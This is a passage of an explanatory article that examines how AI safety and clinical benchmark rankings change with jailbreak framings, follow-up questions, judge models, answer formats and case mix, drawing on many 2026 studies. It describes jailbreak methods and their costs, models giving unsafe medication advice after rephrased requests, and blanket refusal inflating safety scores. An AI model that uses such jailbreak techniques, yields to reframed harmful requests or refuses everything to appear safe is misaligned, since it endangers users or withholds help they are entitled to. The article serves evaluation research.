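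The drop under attack probably occurs because the models recognize the jailbreak framings. These were public and well known, and a developer can train a model to refuse any request that uses one. A low attack success rate may then show only that the model recognizes an old framing. The usual objection to fixed attacks is that they become outdated in this way.

Public jailbreaks also stop working sooner on some developers' models than on others. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A fixed set of public attacks is therefore a reasonable test of whether a developer has dealt with known jailbreaks, which real attackers will also try, but a poor test of how the model would handle a new one. The security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on chemical and biological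 misuse, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

### Refusing everything

A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Tong and colleagues report no results for harmless requests inside the same jailbreak framings, so a model that refused every role-play would look just as safe as one that refused only the harmful requests.

*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first large clinical benchmark to test jailbreaks and needless refusals together. It has more than 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Each prompt takes one of four forms: direct, indirect, obfuscated (with the revealing words replaced) or role-play. The harmless prompts were rewritten in the same ways as the harmful ones, so the benchmark can detect models that refuse a safe question because it looks suspicious.

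All the models did worse on the disguised prompts. Indirect and role-play versions lowered performance the most, and obfuscation lowered it less. The disguises made models answer more of the harmful requests and refuse more of the harmless ones, so the models were worse at telling the two apart (lower discriminability). In contrast, the system prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested mainly changed how readily models refused (the refusal criterion).

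Chen and colleagues show each model's direct and disguised scores only in a chart, so readers can't calculate how much the order changed. Their overall ranking is also hard to interpret. A model gets full marks for answering a harmless request or refusing a harmful one, and some credit for a cautious reply. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first of 26 models, with an average of 0.71. If the four harm levels are equally common, as they were when the researchers began writing prompts, a program that refused everything would score 0.75. It would also score slightly higher than o4-mini on accuracy and F1, the benchmark's two other measures.

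High scores are weak evidence of good judgment. Medalpaca-13B, a medical model from 2023, tied for second place at 0.70, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56. The researchers take such results as a sign that medical training can matter as much as size, but a model that mostly failed to give usable answers could score about the same as Medalpaca-13B.

Some disguised requests may change the question as well as the framing. In one published example, the original request is about how to cause a problem deliberately, while the indirect version is about how the problem can arise by accident. A helpful answer to the indirect version isn't clearly harmful, but the prompt keeps the original's harm rating.

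The tested models date from 2023 to the spring of 2025, so the ranking is out of date. Some models may still benefit far more than others from the same kind of added instruction, as they did with the teen-aware prompt. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the type of disguise and used it to add a warning to the prompt. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 barely improved, but Claude 3.5 Haiku and two small Llama models improved substantially. The classifier was trained on prompts from the same benchmark, so it might miss an unfamiliar disguise.

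Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a newer index whose main score accounts for needless refusals. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first. One of the index's five tests checks whether a model still refuses under common attack techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about the right answer but leaves out most of the difficult cases in medicine.

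### Follow-up questions without a disguise

A model that refuses at first can also comply later without any jailbreak. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn conversations, without adding a system prompt. The user first describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for help with medication. The user then asks for the same help in two differently framed follow-up questions, for example by requesting general education or asking what other patients take. Every model received the same user messages, which were fixed in advance.

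A reply counted as unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, offered a usable alternative or helped the user obtain the medicine. The last column covers only conversations in which the first reply was safe.

| Model | First reply unsafe | Any reply unsafe | Unsafe later, after a safe first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 35.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
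| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 58.8% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 74.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 86.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 97.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 80.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

The ranking by first reply is fairly similar to the ranking over the whole conversation. The top four models keep their order, and three of the 28 model pairs reverse, giving a tau of 0.79. Some of this agreement is automatic, because an unsafe first reply also makes the whole conversation count as unsafe. Comparing the first-reply ranking with the last column, which removes that overlap, reverses four pairs and gives a tau of 0.71.

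These few reversals are better supported than most of those in *ForesightSafety Bench*. In all three pairs of models that switch order between the first two columns, the gap is larger than its margin of error in both columns. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but it gave unsafe advice at some point in nearly every conversation. The models differ by up to 40 points on first replies, so their order there doesn't depend on one or two failures.

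The gaps between models change much more than their order. Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4 are less than 6 points apart on the first reply but almost 39 points apart over the whole conversation. Someone who judged them only on the first reply would probably treat them as equals.

The last column covers only conversations with a safe first reply, 219 for Llama 4 Maverick and 418 for Grok. The danger may have been most obvious in Llama's 219, which would make its later replies look better than they would have on the full set. The one reversal that appears only in this column, between Llama and DeepSeek, is within the margin of error.

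The type of follow-up also matters. After a safe first reply, 80% of second replies were unsafe when the user asked what other people take, compared with 22% when the user asked about getting the medicine from a pharmacy. The settings may matter too, because several models' rates changed, especially Grok's, when Jamil and Schmitt repeated an earlier round of testing under uniform conditions.

*TAF-MED* contains no harmless requests, so a model that never discussed medication would get a perfect score. Such a model would do badly on Gringras's measure of omission harm, which penalizes withheld advice. However, avoiding unsafe replies doesn't always conflict with giving needed advice. Llama 4 Maverick gave the most unsafe first replies on *TAF-MED* and left patients with the least help in Gringras's scenarios.

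### Giving every model a fair attack

Comparing models under jailbreak attacks is fair only if the attacks are equally hard for each model to resist. An attack developed against one model may exploit a weakness the others lack, making that model look worse than a neutral attack would. Testing every model with the same fixed set of attacks avoids deliberate targeting, but the set can still favor one model by chance.

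The ranking also depends on how testers combine results across attacks. Suppose that model X fulfils 10% of harmful requests under each of five attacks, while model Y fulfils none under four of them and 45% under the fifth. Y has the lower average, at 9%, but X is much safer against an attacker who can try all five and settle on the most effective one. *ForesightSafety Bench* reports averages, which describe a model's resistance to a typical attack in the set, so a model with a low average may still be very vulnerable to one attack.

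FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a reliable jailbreak. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques and ran several hundred thousand prompts. The comparison uses the same search method for every model, but the attacks that succeed can differ between models.

| Model | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
|---|---|
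| Claude Fable 5 | None found; above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; above $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |

Each of the two most secure models cost at least $14,000 to break, at least 240 times as much as the least secure. An attack on Grok that worked only in cybersecurity cost $24. Because $14,000 is a lower limit, the results don't show which of the top two is stronger. The announcement gives no scores on direct or harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much the attacks changed the ranking or whether the top two refuse too much.

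An equal search can also favor some models, because a developer that has prepared for the toolkit's techniques will look stronger than one that has prepared for others. The ranking could also change with the attacker's skill, if expertise helps more against some models than others. FAR.AI's main figures are for low-effort attacks, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many reliable jailbreaks.

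Testers must also decide whether they are comparing models or complete services. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include filters, but runs open-weight models locally without filters. Each setup reflects how an attacker would reach that type of model. A hospital that runs an open-weight model behind its own filter would have a different level of protection from the one tested for the ranking.

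Even a small failure rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. In November 2026, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries against Astra and 12 against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and developers can block accounts that fail repeatedly.

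## Order changes caused by answer formats and graders

A role prompt, safety rule or jailbreak framing can change an answer's length, tone and layout as well as its safety. If length, tone or layout affects the grade, two models could swap ranks even though neither has become more or less safe. In the teen-aware comparison, for example, a judge that favored the more cautious tone the prompt encourages would have exaggerated the improvement, perhaps more for some chatbots than for others.

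### How grading errors can change the order

Suppose a judge model labels each answer safe or unsafe. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of truly unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of truly safe answers that it labels safe. If a share *p* of a model's answers is truly unsafe, the measured unsafe rate is

R = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p × (Se + Sp − 1)

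If Se and Sp are the same for every model and the judge does better than guessing, R rises with *p*. A judge that is too strict inflates every score and narrows the gaps between models, but it keeps them in the right order. The order can change only if the judge's error rates differ between models.

In an invented example, 10% of model A's answers and 5% of model B's are unsafe, and the judge flags all of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's safe answers, which are short, and 15% of B's, which are long. The measured unsafe rates are 14.5% for A and 19.3% for B, so B ranks lower even though it is safer. A system prompt that lengthened only B's answers could cause this reversal without changing the safety of either model's answers.

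Judges with similar accuracy can make very different kinds of errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten judge models 600 exam questions with the correct answers and asked whether another model's answers were right. The judges were correct 96.5% of the time on average. But the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between judge models, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. These shares are imprecise because a judge with that accuracy makes only about 20 errors in 600 questions. The accuracy itself may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted the judges' shared verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge setups agreed.

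Safety judgments usually have no answer key, so judges have more room to disagree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the amount of disagreement between judges varied by safety criterion.

### Twelve prompts for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the tested models' answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every answer under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. Some prompts told the judge to check each claim separately, and others asked for an overall verdict. Some also gave it the role of a safety expert. Each combination came in three wordings.

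| Tested model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Ranks, ignoring ties (1 = safest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3–4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 3–5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 4–5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 6 |

The ranking was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between pairs of prompts. Apart from ties, only two pairs of models swapped order in the published rates, both in the middle of the table. The gaps between models were much less stable. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 10 points above GPT-4.1's under one prompt and 32 points above it under another.

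The evidence for a stable ranking is much stronger for last place than for first, although Zhang describes both as stable. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 differed between at least two prompts in 51.5% of the samples. DeepSeek, in last place, changed places with another model in at most 1% of them.

Rewording an instruction mattered more than changing its type. One version, for example, called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator". Within a single type, rewording moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The third wording was the strictest in every type.

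Most of the instability came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across prompts. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the overall rate changed. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A clinical safety test without copyright requests might be much more stable, unless its own items are equally open to interpretation, as requests for advice on stopping a medicine could be.

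Average tau fell to 0.74 when Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 looked like the strictest judge, labeling 14.2% of answers harmful, but it had received all the strict wordings. With the same four prompts, Sonnet labeled 17.0% harmful. This part of the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of its instructions. Without human labels, Zhang can show how much the results vary across prompts but not which prompt is most accurate.

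### The ChatGPT Health dispute

An answer format can cause similar problems before any grading begins. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service soon after its January launch. The study used 60 patient descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, such as by adding a friend's reassurance. The service had to choose one letter, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department), using only the information in the message. The prompt told it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

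In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), the service wrongly chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers covered only two conditions, asthma attacks (28 errors) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes (five errors). The service made no such errors in 128 further answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. Combining the two sets would lower the error rate to 17%, so the 51.6% figure depends heavily on the choice of emergencies.

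In the study's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer suggested letting the service answer freely and sorting its answers into the four levels afterward. The researchers kept the lettered answers because they make scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that open-ended answers might hedge more. They also argued that the test was probably easier than real use, since patients often give incomplete information. An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the service is meant for conversations with follow-up questions, not for a recommendation from one prompt.

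Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with other models in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first, five models averaged 63.6% with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% with natural messages and free answers. In one asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 6 of 25 runs when they had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when they could write freely. The other two, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers concluded that the format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. But they had used their own cases, and the condition with natural messages also removed the system prompt.

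The latest version adds a second experiment with the original 60 descriptions, and the overall effect reverses. The table shows how often six models chose an acceptable level of care. The last two columns use the same patient-style messages and differ only in answer format.

| Model | Original exam-style prompt | Patient's wording, free answer | Patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 85.0% |
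| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.8% | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.8% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| All models | 81.8% | 78.7% | 84.4% |

Between the last two columns, 10 of the 14 untied pairs of models reverse order, giving a tau-b of −0.41. Requiring a letter raised the OpenAI and Claude models' scores by 4 to 13 points and hardly changed the Gemini models'. The average effect of the format is well supported (p = 0.0001), but the individual reversals are not, because with 120 answers per model, the margin of error for a gap between two models is about 10 points, which is larger than any gap in the table.

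On the four emergency descriptions, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt, 50% with free-text answers to the patient-style messages, and 21% when those messages required a letter. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was one level too low. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or they could not check. The two judge models had instructions to score only the main recommendation, so they often graded this answer as a C.

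The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Judges interpreted the free answers, while a program could read the letters directly. The one-letter format also prohibited an explanation, which the original prompt required. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has the same problem. It found gaps of 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended safety tests, but acknowledges that scoring methods alone could produce such gaps.

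*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three smaller open-weight models as they read the same cases. A simple classifier could tell from this activity whether a case was an emergency, about equally well in both formats. The information was weaker at the point where the model chose a letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer, though the researchers don't rule out other differences. Multiple choice lowered the smallest model's score and raised the scores of the other two.

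The format does not explain every error. In the asthma case without measurements, the six models chose emergency care in only 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and 2 of 12 with the one-letter format. The correct answer to this case is disputed. The original study's three physicians worked from clinical guidelines and agreed closely on the triage levels (Fleiss' kappa of 0.90), but the physician who checked the replication's grading did not think emergency care was the only defensible choice.

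The evidence does not fully support either side's first headline. ChatGPT Health often failed to send these asthma patients to the emergency department under this prompt, but 51.6% is not a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general. The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, and neither study tested a conversation in which the patient answers follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend a test with scripted answers to those questions.

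### A safety improvement that depends on the judge

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells a model to list the evidence it has and lacks, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence is insufficient. Four models each answered 300 clinical questions with both an ordinary clinical prompt and the new one. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, checked the answers for unsafe overconfidence, such as a definite diagnosis without enough information.

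| Model | Unsafe overconfidence, ordinary prompt | Unsafe overconfidence, evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus swap places between the two prompts, and the gap between them is larger than its margin of error under both. This is one of the clearer reversals so far, if the judge's scores are accurate.

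When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the average improvement from the prompt was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The judges disagreed on about a third of the answers in the wider set that both graded, and in nearly all of these cases GPT-5.4-nano rated the answer unsafe and Sonnet rated it safe. Switching to Sonnet lowered Gemini's unsafe rate by 54 points and Grok's by less than 5, so the choice of judge accounted for about 49 points of the gap between these two models.

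Physicians reviewed a sample of the disputed answers without knowing the model, prompt or judges' labels. Afrasyab excluded one reviewer's ratings, which were mostly repeated template text. The other two reviewers agreed with Sonnet on all 46 answers they could assess. In a separate sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most physicians considered unsafe, but also flagged 45% of the safe ones.

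Afrasyab concludes that GPT-5.4-nano is a reliable grader for the direction of an effect and for rankings, but not for absolute rates. The conclusion about rankings is doubtful, because the grader's strictness varied so much between the models it graded. The paper charts each model's overall unsafe rate as graded by Sonnet but does not split it by prompt, so readers can't check whether GPT-5.5 and Opus still swap ranks when the prompt changes.

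Other prompts with the same section headings help show whether the judge was just rewarding the layout. On a smaller set of questions, the unsafe rate was 46.7% with the ordinary prompt, 37.7% with the headings alone and 22.9% with the full evidence prompt. It rose to 79.8% when the headings came with an instruction to give a definite answer. The instructions clearly changed the answers, but the 9-point improvement from the headings alone is harder to interpret, because the headings may have improved the models' reasoning or only made the answers look more careful.

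The evidence prompt also made some models less useful. On cases with complete information, Gemini's rate of correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, while GPT-5.5's fell by only 2 percentage points. A single judge model scored these diagnoses too, so humans still need to confirm the exact figures.

### What clinicians prefer and what they rate as safe

Human graders can also produce different rankings, depending on what they are asked to judge. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 votes by clinicians who compared two answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness, where a negative rating meant a clinically significant problem.

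GPT-OSS-120B ranked first by votes, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were negative, the highest share among the 12 models in the paper's table. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last by votes, but only 6.8% of its harmlessness ratings were negative. Ranking the models by their share of negative ratings instead of by votes reverses the order of 30 of the 65 untied pairs (tau-b = 0.08). The paper's chart shows stronger correlations, but they can't be reproduced from the figures in its table.

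The models were not all given the same tasks. Some had to interpret images of heart tracings, and failures on those tasks were very common. The image tasks can't fully explain the reversals, because 12 of the 21 pairs among the seven models that did no image tasks still reverse order. Differences in the text questions could still contribute.

In about 5,000 comparisons with full ratings, clinicians chose the answer they rated as more harmful only 4.0% of the time. In another 42%, they rated the two answers equally harmless, so their choice must have depended on something else. Winning answers tended to be longer. The researchers group length with clarity and completeness as "surface" features, but completeness can matter clinically, since an answer that leaves out a warning sign is less useful to a doctor.

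A system prompt that asks for longer answers could raise a model's rank on a vote-based leaderboard without making the model safer. A leaderboard based on harmlessness ratings might not show the same change.

### Separating the model from the measurement

The easiest check is to grade the stored answers again with a different judge. Since the answers are the same, any change in the order must come from the grading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) did this for nine models on 22 cybersecurity tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and the Spearman correlation between their rankings was 0.98. GPT-5.4, which was also the original judge, came first under both judges, and its score was only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself. This agreement is good evidence for that ranking, but not for rankings on clinical advice, where Afrasyab's two judges agreed on only 67%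 of answers.

When two models swap ranks between two system prompts, researchers should have several judges each grade both models' answers under both prompts. If every judge finds the same reversal, the grader is a less likely explanation. The judges should come from different developers and use several wordings of the grading instructions, because wording had a large effect in Zhang's experiment. Researchers should publish each judge's ranking as well as the average, which can hide a reversal that depends on one judge.

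Several judges can still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Human graders can help detect it if they don't know the model, the system prompt or the judges' verdicts. They should review a random sample as well as the disputed answers, because checking only disputed answers would miss errors that all the judges make. The sample also has to contain enough unsafe answers to estimate a judge's sensitivity precisely and compare it across models. Afrasyab's separate sample had six, which was too few for either.

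It is difficult to hide from graders which prompt was used when the answers contain traces of it, such as an "EVIDENCE MISSING" heading. Using the same headings in both conditions, as Afrasyab's control prompts did, reduces this problem.

Researchers can ask a model to write its advice and then, in the same reply, choose the answer letter that best matches it. A clinician who sees only the advice can also assign a letter. If the model chooses D and the clinician chooses C, the difference comes from translating the advice into a letter. If the advice itself becomes less urgent under a new system prompt, the model's behavior has changed.

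## How well a ranking carries over from one scenario to another

Even careful grading on one test can't show whether the better model would also do better with other patients, on other clinical tasks or inside different software. Four studies from 2026 each tested several models in many situations, and their results show how much of the ranking held from one situation to another.

### Sixteen systems and 25 kinds of chart review

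*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions that hospital staff answer by reading back through a patient's record. In one scenario, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan; in another, whether staff followed the protocol for diabetic ketoacidosis. The benchmark has 25 scenarios with 30 patients each, or 750 cases, all based on real records from one academic hospital. The system searches the record with a fixed set of tools, then answers yes, no, indeterminate because the record lacks the necessary data, or indeterminate because the data are medically ambiguous.

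Overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus to 76.1% for GPT-5.5, but the order often changed within single scenarios. Comparing each of the 120 pairs of systems in all 25 scenarios gives 3,000 comparisons. The system with the lower overall accuracy scored higher in 30.2% of them, and another 12.7% were ties. Fourteen of the 16 systems ranked first or tied for first in at least one scenario. Even so, overall accuracy was strongly correlated with average rank across the scenarios, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 in absolute value.

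| System | All 25 scenarios | Ketoacidosis protocol | Pneumonia severity | Goals of care | Cause of hepatic encephalopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 90% | 53% | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 83% | 47% | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 57% | 47% | 90% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 60% | 17% | 97% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.9% | 67% | 10% | 70% | 63% |
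| Kimi K2.7 Code | 66.5% | 63% | 43% | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66.4% | 23% | 63% | 57% | 67% |

Both findings can be true because a model's high and low results in single scenarios largely cancel out in an average over 25 scenarios. GPT-5.5 has the highest overall accuracy, although it is the sole leader in only one scenario, ketoacidosis. Claude Sonnet 5 is the sole leader in four scenarios but ranks third overall.

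Each scenario also has only 30 cases. If two systems are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the gap between their scores on 30 cases has a standard deviation of about 12 points by chance, while the average gap between two systems' overall scores is only about 4 points. Even if every overall gap held exactly in every scenario, chance differences in which 30 patients each scenario contains would reverse roughly 25% to 31% of the comparisons. The lower figure assumes that systems tend to fail on the same patients, and the higher one that their errors are unrelated. The observed rate of 30.2% is within that range, so it is weak evidence on its own that different systems suit different clinical questions.

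The same caution applies to the 14 leaders. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 are among them only because nine systems tied at 90% on the blood-transfusion scenario. Chatrath and colleagues point out that Kimi K2.7 Code, fourth from last overall, was the sole leader on hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver disease), with 73%. But if all 16 systems had the same true accuracy of 61% on that scenario, we would expect the top score to be about 77% by chance.

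Some of the differences between systems' scores are too large to be due to chance. In about half of the scenarios, the 16 scores are no more spread out than those of 16 equally good systems would be, but on ketoacidosis, goals of care and pneumonia severity, they are spread nearly twice as widely as that. GPT-5.4-mini came last on ketoacidosis, 67 points behind GPT-5.5, but first on pneumonia severity, 53 points ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash. All the cases in a scenario apply the same clinical rules, so a system that misreads one rule may fail on many patients.

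The correlation of 0.94 between overall accuracy and average rank shows only that two summaries of the same 750 answers agree. The generalizability coefficient, G, estimates how well the ranking would carry over to new scenarios. Calculated from the published scores for each scenario, G is about 0.78 for the average over 25 scenarios and 0.12 for a single scenario. With a G of 0.78, about 22% of pairs of systems would change order on another 25 scenarios of the same kind. With a G of 0.12, about 46% would change order between two single scenarios, close to the 50% expected by chance.

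If the 25 scenarios are treated as a sample from a larger set, the calculation also gives a 95% margin of error of nearly 5 points for the difference in overall accuracy between two systems. GPT-5.5 leads each of the next seven systems by less than that.

### The mix of cases

An overall ranking also depends on the proportion of each type of case in the test. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, the correct answer is one of the two indeterminate verdicts in 20% of cases. Based on the published results, GPT-5.5 is right on 80.7% of the cases with a yes-or-no answer and 58.0% of the indeterminate ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is right on 73.2% and 70.7%. GPT-5.5 therefore scores 3.4 points higher overall, but Gemini would score higher if more than about 37% of the cases were indeterminate. A hospital with many incomplete records could reach that share. Chatrath and colleagues chose the mix to test the systems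 and warn that it doesn't reflect how common each answer is in practice.

The order also changes if a correct answer counts only when the system reached it properly. Clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts for each scenario, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone, and a judge model checked each investigation against the list. Under this stricter measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 72.7% to 57.9%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 76.1% to 71.3%. Eighteen of the 120 pairs of systems switch order between the two measures. Both measures use the same answers and patients, so the choice of cases can't explain these reversals, but errors by the judge might explain some of them.

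GPT-5.5 ranks first, but it leads Opus 5 by only half a point. Most of the reference answers came from a vote among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the last two were also tested. The voters had the full grading criteria, which the tested systems did not, and clinicians agreed with the reference answers on 64 of the 70 cases checked. The vote may still have favored GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

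### Different users in mental-health conversations

Changing the user can affect some chatbots more than others, even when the subject stays the same. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play 30 kinds of vulnerable user. Each combined one of five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance, getting help with a risky plan or having a false belief confirmed. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10.

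The chatbots' average concern scores differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. The scores also depended on the combination of chatbot and user, with statistically significant interactions between chatbot and condition and between chatbot and aim. Some chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and both Gemini models, behaved well with some users and badly with others.

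How well a ranking carries over depends more on the size of these interactions than on their statistical significance. The published test statistics imply that differences between the chatbots' averages account for more than three times as much variation as the two interactions together, so most of the broad order should hold from one type of user to another. The tests show that the chatbots' scores shift by different amounts, which can happen without any two chatbots changing places.

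Part of the interaction may come from the scale. A chatbot that averages 1.02 on a scale starting at 1 has almost no room to vary, so it will look consistent whatever its users are like, while scores near the middle can move in both directions. It is therefore hard to tell whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 is equally safe with every user or whether the test was too easy to reveal its weak points.

Claude models also played the user and judged the conversations. To check for bias, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the Sonnet 4.5 test with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, still below GPT-5's 3.02 in the original audit. The researchers conclude that using models from one family did not cause Sonnet's lead, but they compare scores from two different judges, and GPT-5, the stricter judge, might have raised or lowered the other chatbots' scores. Ratings by 27 clinicians offer more general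 support for the original judge, since they correlated with its ratings at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between individual clinicians.

### Cancer guidelines and published cases

Two tests in the same specialty can measure different abilities. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,586 questions based on US cancer guidelines and 419 based on published reports of colorectal cancer patients. In the guideline questions, the model chooses the next step for a described patient or states what information is missing. In the case questions, it recommends a specific treatment. Every model received the same system prompt, and a program scored the answers without using a judge model.

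| Model | Guideline questions | Rank | Published cases | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 1 | 28.0% | 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.5% | 2 | 33.8% | 1 |
| GLM-5 | 32.2% | 3 | 20.7% | 6 |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | 31.8% | 4 | 27.3% | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 31.5% | 5 | 23.4% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.2% | 6 | 25.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 7 | 20.6% | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% | 8 | 19.8% | 8 |
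| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 15.8% | 9 | 19.7% | 9 |

Five of the 36 model pairs reverse order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.72. A different model ranks first, but none of the five reversed pairs has a gap larger than its margin of error in both columns. The models ranked second to sixth on guidelines are statistically indistinguishable there, so their order on guidelines contains little information that could carry over.

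The two versions of GLM provide stronger evidence that the tests differ. Their scores are nearly equal on guidelines, only 0.3 points apart, but the gap on cases is 13 points, well beyond the margin of error.

The case column counts a recommendation as correct only if it matches what the treating doctors did, so it doesn't measure only skill with real patients. Zhang and colleagues note that journals favor unusual cases, in which doctors often depart from standard treatment. A model that recommends the guideline treatment for such a patient can be marked wrong even though its advice is defensible.

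Comparing this study with *CliniCARE-Bench* shows that even a model's general tendencies may not carry over. In the oncology test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other models, meaning that they chose a course of action when they should have asked for information. In the *CliniCARE-Bench* chart reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro committed to an answer on 21.3% of indeterminate cases, compared with 30.7% to 55.3% for the other 15 systems. The two tests define the error differently, and the oncology models answered from a short description, while the chart-review systems could search the record.

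### The same questions in different software

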